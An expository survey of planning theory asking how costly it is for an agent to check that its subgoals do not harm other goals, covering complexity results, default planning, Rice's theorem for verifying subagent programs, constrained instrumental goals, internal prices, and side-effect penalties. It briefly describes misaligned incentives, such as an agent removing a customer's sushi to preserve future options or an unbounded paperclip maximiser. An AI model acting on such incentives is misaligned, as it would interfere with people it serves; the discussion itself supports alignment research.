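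In one of Bylander's tractable cases, each action has at most one precondition and the number of goals has a fixed limit g. The planner then only has to consider combinations of at most g conditions. With 100 conditions there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so going from two goals to three multiplies the number of combinations by about 33. With no limit on the number of goals, the problem is PSPACE-complete. These are worst-case search sizes, but they show that an extra goal can require far more computation than a count of pairwise checks suggests.

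A planner might save work by first checking whether it can safely solve a problem one part at a time. *Complexity Results for Serial Decomposability* (Bylander, 1992) analyses one version of this test, based on a property described by Richard Korf. A problem has this property if its variables can be ordered so that each action's effect on a variable depends only on that variable and the ones before it. A planner can then set the variables one after another, using prepared sequences of actions that may disturb earlier variables but always restore them. People solve Rubik's Cube this way. With serializable subgoals, by contrast, the planner never has to undo an earlier subgoal, even temporarily.

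Korf's method also requires that no action lead from a solvable state to an unsolvable one. Bylander proved that deciding whether a problem meets both this requirement and the ordering requirement is PSPACE-complete, assuming that the planner can compute the result of each action in polynomial time. In the worst case, then, checking whether it is safe to solve a problem part by part is as hard as planning itself. Deciding whether an action violates the ordering requirement is only NP-complete, so if NP and PSPACE differ, as is generally believed, the extra difficulty comes from ruling out dead ends.

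### Threats that the planner has to infer

All these results assume that the planner has a complete list of what its actions do. In *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents*, the philosopher John Pollock argued that an agent in a complex environment can't have such a list.

An agent that plans backwards from a goal makes a separate plan for each thing it needs and then merges those plans. To light a fire, for example, it plans separately for getting a match and getting tinder. Standard planning programs first look up the effects of every step in a table and merge the subplans only if they find no unresolved threat. But an agent that has to build up its own knowledge must infer many effects. For example, one subplan might store solvent in a basement while another lights the boiler there. The agent may know a lot about vapour and flames but have never stored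 the fact that these two plans together cause an explosion.

Pollock assumes that the agent reasons in at least first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about all or some objects. A program can list everything that follows from the agent's knowledge, but no program can decide, for every statement, whether it will ever appear on the list. If one subplan damages the other, the search will eventually find a proof, but if the subplans are compatible, it may go on forever. The agent therefore can't conclude that there is no threat just because it hasn't found one yet, and if it insists on certainty before merging its subplans, it may never finish a plan. Checking whether a subgoal is already true can raise the same problem.

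A different kind of planning program wouldn't help. Pollock states a theorem about rules of the form "doing A in circumstances C brings about G". Suppose a program can list all the true rules, but no program can decide whether an arbitrary rule is true. Then no program can list exactly the working plans, each paired with the problem it solves.

In outline, for any possible harmful effect, we can devise a problem and a plan that works only if the action doesn't have that effect. A program that listed all the working plans would therefore identify every absent harmful effect, while the program that lists the true rules identifies those that are present. Running both together would settle each case in finite time, which contradicts the assumption that no program can do this.

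The result depends on how much the agent can infer. Erol et al. (1995) proved that for many kinds of STRIPS problem, a program can list the problems that have solutions. Pollock replies that they assume a fixed, finite set of actions with known effects, whereas his agent may have to discover new effects while it plans. An agent could use a weaker language in which every search for threats ends, but it would miss any threat that the language can't express, and the search might still take far too long. Real agents have finite memories, so they can't search forever, but in practice they run out of time first, usually without knowing whether any threats remain undetected.

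### Merging plans by default

Pollock's remedy is for the agent to merge its subplans and provisionally conclude that the merged plan will work. It then looks for threats and withdraws the conclusion if it finds one. If it has found none by the time it needs to act, it carries out the plan. He thinks people already plan this way.

When the agent finds a threat, it tries to repair the plan. It may be able to move the harmful step to a time when it does no damage, or it can add a step that prevents the circumstances in which the harm occurs. For example, if charging damages only a full battery, the robot can run the battery down first. *Reasoning Defeasibly about Plans* (Pollock, 1998) describes a planner built on these principles within OSCAR, Pollock's program for general reasoning.

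OSCAR ignores a possible threat unless it can show that the harmful circumstances could actually arise. Many other planners reorder the steps to avoid every possible threat without first showing that it is real. This saves work, but unnecessary restrictions on the order can cause trouble later. Pollock proved that if OSCAR has all the relevant facts and searches systematically, its planner accepts only working plans and finds one whenever one exists.

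Without all the facts, the guarantee is weaker. Pollock explains in *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR* that, in suitable conditions, the program will eventually settle on every conclusion that survives all possible arguments and abandon every one that doesn't. But it may never be able to stop reasoning, so there is no guarantee that its present conclusion will last. Further reasoning can overturn a plan even if the agent learns nothing new.

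The agent must also protect the plans it has already made. Pollock, in *Against Optimality*, calls the combination of all its unfinished plans the master plan, M. The value of adding a new plan P is

EV(M + P) − EV(M),

where EV is expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A new plan can look excellent on its own and still score badly here because it ruins an older one. Planning everything afresh isn't feasible. An agent that distinguishes only 300 true-or-false properties faces about 10⁹⁰ possible situations, more than the number of elementary particles in the universe by the estimate Pollock uses.

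Pollock therefore has the agent assume by default that the value of two merged plans is the sum of their separate values. He also assumes that feasible reasoning will reveal the exceptions, and that the agent can often repair them without starting again. A side-effect check is reliable only if feasible reasoning does reveal the exceptions. This may well be true in familiar surroundings, but it is an assumption about the world, and Pollock's theorem shows that logic alone can't guarantee it.

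Planning by default works well when the agent can undo its mistakes. If the harm is irreversible, discovering the threat afterwards doesn't help. How long the agent should search before acting depends on how much damage a threat could do. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan has a 1% chance of containing an undiscovered threat, and that each hour of searching finds half of any threats that remain. The first hour then prevents, on average, 0.5% of the loss the threat would cause. If the damage would take four hours to repair, that hour of searching saves about a minute of work on average, so the agent should act without searching. If the threat would destroy equipment that took 100,000 hours to build, the first hour saves 500 hours on average, and the agent should search for nine hours before acting.

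These calculations require an estimate of how quickly a search finds threats. When an agent infers threats in first-order logic, no computable formula gives a limit on how long it may have to search before finding a threat that exists. Past experience with similar plans may provide a good estimate, but the agent has little such experience when an action is unfamiliar and irreversible.

One answer is to always restrict the agent to reversible actions. According to Brafman and Domshlak, the Burton spacecraft controller needed this constraint because it had to react without analyzing consequences at length, and could otherwise have reached a dead end. A less strict agent could plan by default when its actions are reversible and search longer when they aren't, but it would have to determine which actions are reversible. An action is reversible if some plan leads back to the earlier state, and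 deciding whether such a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in general.

### Subgoals achieved by building a program

Yudkowsky claims that most choices need no check against distant goals, but he makes an exception when an agent searches so broadly that it might build another superintelligence to lay its rails. Computability theory shows how hard the checks could then become. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about properties of the function a program computes, that is, of the outputs it gives for each input. No algorithm can decide correctly for all programs whether they have such a property, unless every program has it or none does.

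Suppose an agent wants a program to schedule deliveries and needs to know whether a candidate will ever output the command "melt down the rails". If the agent had a checker that always answered this correctly, it could use the checker to find out whether any given program, R, eventually stops. It would write a new program that runs R in isolation, ignores R's output, and then outputs the command. The new program outputs the command if and only if R stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it stops, so no such checker can exist. The same applies to checking an arbitrary agent built to achieve a subgoal, if a program controls that agent.

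The proof assumes that the program has unlimited time and memory. If the program must stop within a million steps, the agent can test it on any one input by running it, but there may be too many inputs to test them all. A 40-bit input, for example, has about a trillion possible values. If the program has limited memory but no time limit, the question is decidable, but the program may pass through exponentially many states before it does any harm.

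Rice's theorem rules out a checker that handles every program, but a planner can limit itself to building things it knows how to check. It can write each program together with a proof that the program is harmless, or use a programming language that doesn't allow endless loops. It can also run the program behind a filter that blocks the dangerous command, and verify only the filter.

A checker that always gives an answer and never approves a harmful program must reject some harmless ones, because Rice's theorem rules out a perfect checker. The rejected programs may include the most useful ones, so an agent that wants a very capable assistant may have to choose between one it can verify and a more useful one it can't. A proof also covers only the harms that the agent has described. For example, blocking the command to melt the rails doesn't stop a delivery program from sending so many carts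 that the rails wear out.

### What this means for an ordinary agent

Bylander's main theorem allows plans that are too long for an ordinary agent to carry out. If the length of the plan can't exceed some fixed power of the size of the problem, finding one is in NP, because the planner can check a proposed plan quickly by simulating it. Planning can still be hard when plans are short. Bylander's case in which actions never make a condition false is NP-complete, even though no plan needs more steps than there are conditions. For actions with one precondition and one effect, the complexity of planning is an open question. Edelkamp and colleagues ran a program for solving logical puzzles on small instances to investigate whether solvable problems of this kind always have short plans.

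These theorems rule out a method that is both fast and always correct, but a competent agent doesn't need one. It can accept a small risk, reject some plans that would have been safe, or spend a long time on the occasional hard case. It can also keep to problems whose structure guarantees easier checks. Bylander noted in 1994 that NP-complete problems seem to be hard only in narrow ranges, though there was little research on PSPACE-complete ones at the time. He expected researchers to analyse many special-purpose planning problems and find ways to encode them in a general-purpose planner, much as programmers write different algorithms in one programming language.

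The theorems still limit the claim that every competent agent already checks its subgoals, because no agent checks them completely in a rich enough environment. A successful agent must therefore rely on defaults, restrictions or experience that happen to suit its surroundings. This is as true of an agent that hoards resources as of one that makes paperclips, so the general hardness of checking is no evidence that the paperclip maker has a special disadvantage. To show that it has one, a critic would need a case in which the paperclip goal itself makes the search much larger, as a third goal can in Bylander's example.

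## Proofs about which decompositions make checking cheap

A planner can avoid the worst of this difficulty if its problem has a structure that lets it solve one part at a time, with a proof that the parts will fit together at the end. Theorists have found several such structures, but each guarantee has conditions that a real problem may not meet.

### Putting subgoals in a safe order

In 1987, Richard Korf introduced the idea of serializable subgoals, which a planner can achieve in some order without undoing an earlier one. For an order to be safe whichever route the planner takes, the planner must always be able to achieve the next subgoal while keeping the earlier ones.

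The two subgoals of Sussman's problem fail this test in both orders, but the planner can fix this by adding a third subgoal, that C is on the table, and achieving it first. With C on the table, the planner can always get B onto C without moving C, and then A onto B without moving B or C.

Putting subgoals in a safe order saves a lot of search. Suppose ten actions are available in every state and the goal is 12 steps away. An exhaustive search may have to examine 10¹² sequences of actions. If four subgoals in a safe order divide the route into stretches of three steps, the planner needs four searches of about 1,000 sequences each. The route through the subgoals may be longer than the direct one, but even with five steps per stretch, the planner examines only 400,000 sequences.

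A safe order also simplifies the side-effect check. The planner only has to reject actions that undo a subgoal it has already achieved. It doesn't have to predict whether an action will hinder later subgoals, because the order guarantees that it can still reach them. But someone has to establish that the order is safe, and Bylander's result on serial decomposability shows how hard a similar question can be.

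For some problems the planner can establish this easily. Brafman and Domshlak studied problems in which each action changes only one condition, which is common in hardware because engineers usually command each component separately. They describe such a problem with a causal graph, which has a node for each condition and an arrow from p to q if some action that changes q requires p to have a particular value. In their spacecraft example, a valve responds to its driver only when a safety unit indicates that it is safe, and the driver responds to two switches, so the arrows run from the switches to the driver, and from the driver and the safety unit to the valve.

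If the graph has no cycles and every action is reversible, the planner can work backwards along the arrows. It sets the valve first, then the driver, then the switches. Moving the driver afterwards does not disturb the valve, because in this model the valve stays where it is until another action changes it. The planner can test the graph for cycles in time proportional to the graph's size, so here it can quickly confirm that it may solve the problem part by part.

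Without reversibility, this simple method is guaranteed to work only if the graph is a single chain. If the graph is a tree, the planner can still find a plan in polynomial time, but it has to choose carefully which subgoal to achieve next. Brafman and Domshlak proved that planning remains polynomial for a wider class of graphs, in which there is only one route between any two nodes, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and each node has at most a fixed number of incoming arrows. Under a slightly weaker restriction, which allows at most one route that follows the arrows between any two nodes, deciding whether a plan exists is NP-complete. They conclude that finding a safe order can be hard even when the graph has no cycles, and that planning can stay hard when the planner already knows the order.

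One reason is that the plan itself may be very long. Brafman and Domshlak describe a problem that has no cycles and only reversible actions, yet its shortest plan is exponentially long. A row of switches, based on an old puzzle with linked rings, shows how this can happen. The agent can flip the first switch at any time, but it can flip any other switch only if the one just before it is on and all the earlier ones are off. All the switches start off, and the goal is to have only the last one on.

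With three switches, the agent needs seven moves, flipping switches 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2 and 1 in that order. With n switches it needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 30 switches take more than a billion. Yet the subgoals are serializable, because the agent can turn on the last switch and then turn off the others, from the second-to-last back to the first, without disturbing any it has finished with. Each check involves at most 30 switches, but turning on the last switch takes over 500 million moves.

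The number of routes through the causal graph can help predict this. In the row of 30 switches, where every switch has an arrow to every later one, about 268 million routes lead from the first to the last. Brafman and Domshlak used the number of routes to prove a limit on how hard planning can be, and they suggest that engineers could use the causal graph to judge how a hardware design will affect a machine's ability to plan. Their results don't cover actions that change two things at once, such as driving a van, which moves the van and burns fuel.

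### Counting the facts to track together

Even with a safe order, the planner can do harm while solving each subgoal. Bonet and Geffner (2023), in *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width*, analyse the width of a problem, which is roughly the number of conditions a planner has to track together to find a shortest plan.

The measure comes with a search method called IW(k). IW(k) explores states in order of their distance from the initial state and discards any state that doesn't contain a new combination of at most k conditions. With k = 1, it keeps a state only if some condition has become true for the first time in the search.

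Clearing a buried block has width 1. The agent picks up the top block, puts it on the table, picks up the next one, and so on. Each move makes something true for the first time, and the agent doesn't have to remember anything else.

Putting block x on block y when both are buried in different towers has width 2. After clearing x, the agent has to clear y without covering x again. With k = 1, the program may already have generated states where the agent holds each of the blocks above y while x is still buried. If so, it discards the later states where x is clear as well, because no single condition in them is new. With k = 2, it keeps them because "holding this block while x is clear" is a new pair, in which the second condition serves as a side-effect check.

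Bonet and Geffner define a problem's width using sets of combinations of conditions. A set is admissible if one of its combinations is true at the start and every shortest plan for a combination in the set either is a shortest plan for the whole problem or can be extended by one action into a shortest plan for another combination in the set. The width is the smallest number k for which some admissible set contains only combinations of k or fewer conditions.

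If a problem has N conditions and at most b actions are possible in any state, IW(k) expands at most Nᵏ states and takes time on the order of

b × N²ᵏ⁻¹.

This assumes that each action changes only a limited number of conditions. Describing ten blocks and a gripper takes N = 121 conditions, so the program expands at most 121 states for k = 1, 14,641 for k = 2 and about 1.8 million for k = 3. For k = 4 the limit is 214 million, which is no help because the problem has only about 105 million states. Each extra condition tracked multiplies the upper limit on running time by N², which is 14,641 here.

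The program can find a plan without knowing the width in advance by trying k = 0, 1, 2 and so on until one works, and the last attempt takes most of the total time. However, the search can grow too much from one value of k to the next. In one class of video games, k = 1 explored too few states and k = 2 too many, so researchers had the program track only selected pairs.

Blocks-world problems with whole towers as goals have no fixed limit on their width. A planner can solve them quickly only by splitting the goal into single conditions and achieving them one at a time. Bonet and Geffner proved that this approach takes polynomial time if each subproblem's width is below some fixed limit and solving the subproblems greedily always reaches the goal. They also developed a language for writing sketches, which are sets of rules that specify which subgoals to pursue next. A person can write a sketch,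 or a program can learn one from small examples and reuse it on large ones, which is a form of amortisation.

Bonet and Geffner explain why so many test problems have low width. They show that width stays low across a class of problems if a single policy solves all of them optimally and an agent can follow it by tracking small combinations of conditions. Their result does not guarantee that such a policy exists for building a factory.

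Width also makes Yudkowsky's claim more precise. A plan with 25 subgoals can have low width if the agent needs to track only a few facts during each one. But a distant goal that requires the agent to protect one more fact throughout the plan may raise the width by one, which multiplies the upper limit on search time by N². If the agent can rule out in advance every action that endangers this fact, it has nothing extra to track, though it may need a longer plan.

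### Summaries of plans with open details

The planner in Sussman's problem missed a threat because it hadn't yet planned how to free A. Summary information deals with this by recording in advance what each subplan might involve. *Threats on Summary Conditions* (Clement, Durfee and Barrett, 2007) describes how agents can use these records to coordinate their plans. Each plan is a hierarchy with single actions at the bottom. Above them, some plans consist of several subplans that the agent must carry out, and others offer a choice between alternative methods.

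A summary lists the conditions that a plan needs or changes, and marks each one as "must" or "may". Suppose an agent can deliver a parcel by van or by bicycle. Both methods need a packed parcel, so the summary for the delivery contains "must have a packed parcel". Only the van needs fuel, so the summary contains "may need fuel".

The program builds the summaries from the bottom of the hierarchy up. When a plan offers a choice of methods, a condition stays a "must" only if it is a "must" for every method. When a plan requires all of its subplans, their needs normally pass up unchanged. But if an earlier subplan always supplies what a later one needs, the program leaves that condition out of what the parent plan needs from outside. If the earlier subplan only might supply it, the need becomes a "may". The program can store these summaries and reuse them whenever the plan comes up.

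A threat exists if one plan may undo a condition in another plan's summary. If the first plan must undo the condition and the second must have it, no choice of methods or additional ordering can resolve the threat. With n plans and c conditions in each summary, the program compares each of the nc conditions with up to nc others, which takes on the order of n²c² steps.

For 20 subgoals with five summary conditions each and ten methods for achieving each subgoal, the program makes about (20 × 5)² = 10,000 comparisons. There are 10²⁰ ways to choose one method for every subgoal, and checking them all at a billion per second would take over 3,000 years.

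This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the summaries, because finding conflicts doesn't require checking every combination. A program could compare the 200 methods directly, which would take about (200 × 5)² = 1,000,000 comparisons. The larger saving is in the later search for 20 methods that are all compatible. This search can take exponential time, and the planner still has to do it if the direct comparison finds some conflicts. If the summaries show no threats, any choice of methods will work and the planner can skip the search.

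Clement and colleagues illustrate this with a factory where three managers plan production, maintenance and the movement of parts. If the three plans can run in any order, they may conflict over machines and transport. If the managers agree to run them in a certain sequence, they can tell from the summaries alone that the plans will work whichever methods each manager chooses, although this may take longer than overlapping the plans. In another case, calibrating a machine is certain to make it unavailable for a job that needs it, so the managers can reject the combination straight away.

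Most cases fall between these two. An agent may have to search through exponentially many schedules to determine exactly whether some choice and schedule could work. Clement and colleagues use a quick test that checks only for conditions that one plan must undo, so it can miss an impossible combination. For example, a step may be certain to spoil a condition for one of two plans, but not certain to spoil it for either plan in particular. The test then detects no conflict, and the planner discovers the problem only when it expands the plans.

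Summaries can also raise false alarms. The delivery by van or bicycle "may need fuel", so any plan that empties the tank appears to threaten it, even though the agent could take the bicycle. If every method for a task uses either the oven or the van but not both, the summary lists each as "may" and omits the fact that the task never uses both. Clement and colleagues proved that their test for complete safety passes exactly when every set of plans that could have produced the same summaries is completely safe, so the agent's actual plans may be safe even when the test fails.

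Summaries work best when subplans share many conditions. If ten subplans with five conditions each share none, their parent's summary has 50 conditions, and the summary one level further up has 500. Comparing 20 plans at that level takes about 100 million steps, instead of the 10,000 needed if each summary had only five conditions. A summary that long is little more than a copy of everything below it. A programmer can shorten it by merging conditions, such as replacing 12 particular tools with "may need tools", but this produces more false alarms.

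### Rules against hindering other subgoals

Summaries describe plans already in the agent's library, but an agent may also need to protect plans it hasn't thought of yet. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, argue that subgoals naturally come with standing constraints that protect such plans. They imagine someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake. This person wouldn't mind if the oven melted once the cake was done, but must not melt it or break the eggs while getting cocoa. Like the subgoals in Yudkowsky's chain, getting cocoa carries an unstated condition that protects the rest of the plan.

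A restaurant chef needs broader rules. The chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so it makes sense not to waste ingredients or damage tools that likely dishes might need. Other chefs also have to be able to find the eggs. Wentworth and Lorell point out that many dishes depend on the same few things, such as clean plates, counter space and money. A chef who keeps these available will rarely interfere with anyone else's work. They suggest building an AI that has only goals of this constrained kind and no distant goal. They hope such an AI would avoid interfering with people and behave predictably.

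A commenter on the essay explained how such rules could save computation. An agent that restricts itself to local, reversible changes can skip forward checks, which take far more computation when it pursues several subgoals at once because it has to consider combinations of moves. If ten robots each have eight possible moves, there are over a billion combinations to forward-check. Comparing each of the 80 individual moves with 20 rules takes only 1,600 comparisons.

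This works only if every combination of permitted moves is harmless. With the three errands that each use 40% of a tank of fuel, a rule that no errand may empty the tank permits all three, which together need more than a full tank. A rule that no errand may use more than a third of the tank is safe, but it forbids all of these errands, even if the agent only wants to do two. Rules that apply to each move regardless of the others have to allow for the worst case, so they exclude a lot of harmless behaviour.

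The same commenter worried that real agents would have this problem everywhere, and argued that constraints are usually "either brittle or crippling". A strict rule in favour of reversible actions would stop an agent from baking a cake, because cracking eggs is irreversible. If the rule has enough exceptions to allow normal cooking, a clever agent may find a harmful action that fits one of them. The commenter preferred that agents have a rough sense of how reversible actions normally are, and a habit of stopping to ask when an action seems to fall outside that range. Routine checks then take little computation, but someone has to be available to answer the agent's questions.

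Another objection is that progress often involves temporary damage. A restaurant may have to close for renovation, leaving its chefs unable to cook, before it can serve more customers. A rule that applies to every step would forbid the renovation. The agent could apply the rule only to the final result of a subplan, but predicting that result again requires a forward check, though over a shorter distance.

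Adversaries cause a different problem. Some commenters pointed to policing and war, where the purpose is to hinder someone else's subgoals. Bombs destroy whatever is nearby, and an opponent can exploit an agent that is predictable or leaves its supplies where others can find them. One reply was that even opponents have reasons to avoid side effects that would harm their own plans. This is partly true, but those reasons protect only what both sides need.

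The rules also depend on the world staying divided in the same way. A commenter noted that most objects affect only what is near them, so moving an object can change what it affects. Getting cocoa is a separate task from mixing the batter only while the bowls and the oven stay where they are. On this account, the agent should mainly protect the arrangements that keep its tasks separate. Another reader repeatedly split personal goals into subgoals and found that the pieces didn't look like natural modules, but considered this weak evidence.

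Wentworth and Lorell have no theorem yet, but they propose choosing a class of optimisation problems, dividing the problems into parts, and writing out the implied constraints to see whether the same ones keep appearing. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) groups their idea with attempts to make AI systems minimise their impact on the world. It argues that limiting impact can't separate good advice from manipulation, because both can greatly change what a person goes on to do.

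In the discussion of that essay, one commenter argued that any general intelligence that hands subproblems to separate solvers needs such rules internally, to stop the solvers from overwriting each other's goals. The essay's author doubted that people work this way, and gave the example of someone with ten minutes to dry a wool sweater, who avoids a very hot dryer because they keep the larger goal of looking nice in mind. That would be a forward check running constantly in the background. The commenter replied that people often get caught up in a subgoal and forget what it was for. The author agreed, but said that people notice the failure later and learn from it. As with Pollock's planning by default, learning this way works only if the person survives the mistake.

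### Prices for shared resources

Some conflicts arise only because subplans draw on the same limited supply. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's essay suggested that a single powerful agent could handle these with an internal market. The agent would set prices for things like iron ore and hours of robot time, let each subplan choose what is worth buying, and keep adjusting the prices. A well-known mathematical result underlies this suggestion, and a small example is enough to derive it.

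Suppose two subplans share six units of a resource. If they use x and y units, the agent gains

12x − x² + 8y − y², with x + y ≤ 6.

On their own, the subplans would choose x = 6 and y = 4, which makes ten units in total. The agent therefore charges a price p for each unit. One subplan now maximises 12x − x² − px and the other maximises 8y − y² − py. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

x = (12 − p)/2 and y = (8 − p)/2.

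Together the subplans use 10 − p units, so a price of 4 brings the total down to six. The subplans then choose x = 4 and y = 2, and the agent gains 44. It would gain 42 if they shared the six units equally, and 36 if the first subplan took all six.

No other division can do better. For any x and y that satisfy the limit, 4(6 − x − y) is zero or more, so adding it to the agent's gain can't make the total smaller than the gain. The sum is

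(8x − x²) + (4y − y²) + 24.

The first bracket is at most 16 and the second at most 4, so the gain is at most 44. Each bracket involves only one subplan, so neither requires any information about the other. The price is all the information needed about the harm a subplan does by using up the resource.

The agent can find the price by trial and error, starting at zero, where the subplans use four units too many. If it raises the price by half the excess each round, the price moves to 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, and approaches 4. If it instead changes the price by twice the excess, the price alternates between 0 and 8 forever. For the ten robots, evaluating 80 moves against 20 prices takes about 1,600 operations per round, so 50 rounds would take 80,000. That is more than the standing constraints needed but far less than a billion, and the robots can use the whole supply instead of each staying within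 a fixed share.

The guarantee depends on convexity. Each subplan's benefit must be concave, meaning that each extra unit is worth no more than the one before. The possible choices must form a convex set, so that any mixture of two possible plans is also possible. Some plan, such as using nothing, must also stay strictly within the limits. Under these conditions, there is a price at which the best joint plan is also best for each subplan. In the example, each extra unit is worth strictly less than the one before, so each subplan has only one best choice and the agent has no ties to break.

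The convexity condition fails when the agent must either do an errand in full or skip it. Suppose one errand uses 60% of a tank and is worth 9, and two others use 50% each and are worth 7 each. The best plan is to do the two smaller errands, worth 14 in total. They are worth doing only if a hundredth of a tank costs at most 0.14. At any such price, the large errand is also worth doing, but all three together need 160% of a tank. No price leads the agent to the best plan, so it has to compare combinations of errands.

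In the comments, a supporter of the market idea mentioned two assumptions, that agents never prefer less of a good to more and that one agent's demand doesn't depend on what others have. The idea also requires convexity. Readers also discussed interdependent demand. If two social networks are valuable only when everybody is on the same one, there are two stable outcomes, and prices alone don't determine which is better. If one person wants a luxury bag only while it is exclusive and another wants it only because the first has one, demand may cycle forever. The parts of a single plan can depend on each other in similar ways, for instance when two teams can use either of two types of screw but both need the same type.

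The most serious gap is side effects that have no price. Suppose each unit of the resource that the first subplan uses also does damage worth 6 elsewhere. At a price of 4, the subplans still choose x = 4 and y = 2, and the damage cuts the agent's real gain from 44 to 20. If the agent charges the first subplan an extra 6 per unit, the price of the resource settles at 1, the subplans choose x = 2.5 and y = 3.5, and the real gain is 24.5. But the agent can charge for the damage only if it knows about it, and finding out is itself a side-effect check.

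The commenter who proposed the market thought that an agent that understood its own plans would notice such effects and price them. The commenter who had described forward checks mostly agreed, but argued that some prices might take more computation to calculate than avoiding the effect would. For example, damage to a reputation is hard to price because people react to an agent's actions in complicated ways. The agent might do better to follow a cautious rule and forward-check the occasional exception. A supporter of Wentworth and Lorell's idea replied that hard constraints were only meant as an illustration, and that a common system of property rights would express the same thing.

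A sensible planner would probably use all three methods. Prices suit divisible resources that many subplans use, such as energy or computing time. A simple limit works better when damage is sudden, as with a bridge that carries nine carts safely but collapses under ten. Forward checks are left for unusual actions that no price or rule covers.

### Protecting goals that the agent doesn't know yet

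The restaurant chef has to avoid harming subgoals that don't exist yet. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turned this idea into a calculation. In addition to the reward for its present task, the agent receives a bonus for still being able to do other tasks afterwards. For a state s, the bonus is essentially

β × Σ F(i) × γ^N(i, s),

where the sum runs over the possible future tasks i. F(i) is the probability of task i, N(i, s) is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from s, and β sets the importance of the bonus. The discount γ is slightly less than 1, so that slower tasks count for less. With γ = 0.95, a task ten steps away contributes 0.60 times its probability. If the agent makes a mess and the task now takes 20 steps, it contributes 0.36 times its probability. If the agent has broken something the task needs,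 the contribution is zero.

This bonus can give the agent an incentive to interfere with what people are doing. If a customer is about to eat a plate of sushi, the agent might take the plate away, because future tasks that involve the sushi will be impossible once it is eaten. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent's state with a default state, for instance the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. They replace N(i, s) with the larger of the numbers of steps for the two states, so a task that would have become impossible anyway contributes nothing. They proved that this removes the incentive to interfere when the environment is deterministic. In small simulated worlds, the method also avoided side effects more effectively than a penalty on irreversible actions.

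Checking whether a subgoal undermines future goals requires a lot of computation, because every future goal is a planning problem of its own. Suppose a small world has 10,000 states and five actions in each. A program can find the number of steps from every state to one goal by searching backwards from the goal, which means looking at about 50,000 transitions. If every state could be a future goal, the total is about 500 million. Adding ten true-or-false conditions to the world could multiply the number of states by 1,024, and the total computation by about a million. The agent also has to predict what would have happened by default.

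Sampling tasks can save computation. Checking 100 random tasks in the small world takes only five million steps. But if some harm ruins one task in 100, the sample has a 37% chance of missing it. That may be acceptable if all the tasks are about equally important, but not if the harm ruins the most important one.

Wentworth and Lorell's short list of widely useful things suggests a way to approximate the check with less computation. A chef who keeps track of plates, counter space and money checks three quantities, however many dishes are on the menu. These checks will miss harm to any dish that depends on something else, such as the kitchen's only fish kettle. If the chef learns which dishes customers order, it may be enough to add the kettle to the list.

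## Proofs about how far ahead a planner must look

A planner can also save computation by looking only a few steps ahead. This requires no summary information and no safe order of subgoals, but the planner will miss any harm that appears beyond those steps. How much that matters depends on how much of a plan's value comes late and how strongly the next action affects that late value.

### The value of the ignored steps

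Most theorists score plans by their rewards. Suppose the planner receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and, as in the bonus for future tasks, discounts a reward t steps away by multiplying it by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts 37% as much as an immediate one.

If the planner adds up only the first k rewards, the ones it ignores are worth most when every one of them is 1. Their total is therefore at most

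γᵏ + γᵏ⁺¹ + γᵏ⁺² + … = γᵏ/(1 − γ).

This is also the most the planner can lose by choosing the plan with the best first k steps. The chosen plan earns at least as much over those steps as the best overall plan, and its later rewards can't be negative, so the best overall plan can beat it by at most what the best overall plan earns after step k.

A whole plan is worth at most 1/(1 − γ), so the ignored steps beyond the first k contribute at most a fraction γᵏ of that maximum. To bring this fraction below 1%, the planner must look 44 steps ahead for γ = 0.9, 459 for γ = 0.99, and 4,603 for γ = 0.999.

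These figures assume that the planner chooses once and then follows its plan. A planner that chooses again at every step can make a new mistake each time. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) shows that if each choice is within β of the best one, the total loss is at most β/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a total loss below 1% of the maximum takes 917 steps of lookahead instead of 459.

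Searching that far exhaustively is impossible. With two possible actions at each step, a tree of depth 459 has 2⁴⁵⁹ branches, or about 10¹³⁸. A computer that examines a billion branches per second would reach a depth of about 30 in one second and 55 in a year.

The bound is also less reassuring for an agent with a distant goal, because it assumes that late rewards matter little. At γ = 0.99, an outcome 1,000 steps away counts for 0.004% of its full value, so a planner that ignores it is still correctly pursuing its goal, which gives that outcome almost no weight. An agent that cares only about how many paperclips exist at the end doesn't discount at all, so the bound does not limit how much it can lose by cutting its lookahead short.

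### Sampling possible futures

The search gets larger still if actions have uncertain results. Researchers usually model this with a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each next state. There may be millions of next states, or infinitely many, so the planner can't examine them all even one step ahead.

Kearns and colleagues showed that it doesn't have to. Their planner has a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state. From the current state, the planner tries each action C times. It does the same from each state it reaches, and continues to a depth of H. It gives the states at the bottom a value of zero and works back up the tree with the rule

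V(s) = max over actions a of [reward for a in s + γ × average V of the C sampled next states].

At the top, it takes the action with the highest estimate.

With b actions, this takes on the order of (bC)ᴴ steps, however many states the world has. The planner needs only an average, and the sample size for a reliable average depends on how much the values vary. Similarly, an opinion poll of a large country doesn't need more respondents than a poll of a small one.

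The number of samples still grows exponentially with depth. With two actions and ten samples of each, a search of depth 5 takes about three million samples, and one of depth 10 takes ten trillion. The proof requires far more samples per action. For γ = 0.5 and an allowed error of 10% of the maximum, the formulas give a depth of 8 and over five million samples per action, or about 10⁵⁶ samples in all. The theorem shows that the number of states isn't the obstacle, but it doesn't provide a practical planner.

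Kearns and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the work. The planner can take fewer samples deeper in the tree, where discounting makes errors less important. One such scheme reduces the running time to the square root of what it was. The planner can also merge branches that reach the same state after the same number of steps. With merging, a tree of depth 459 has at most 459,000 nodes if the planner can reach only 1,000 states. The figure of 10¹³⁸ applies only if the branches keep leading to new states.

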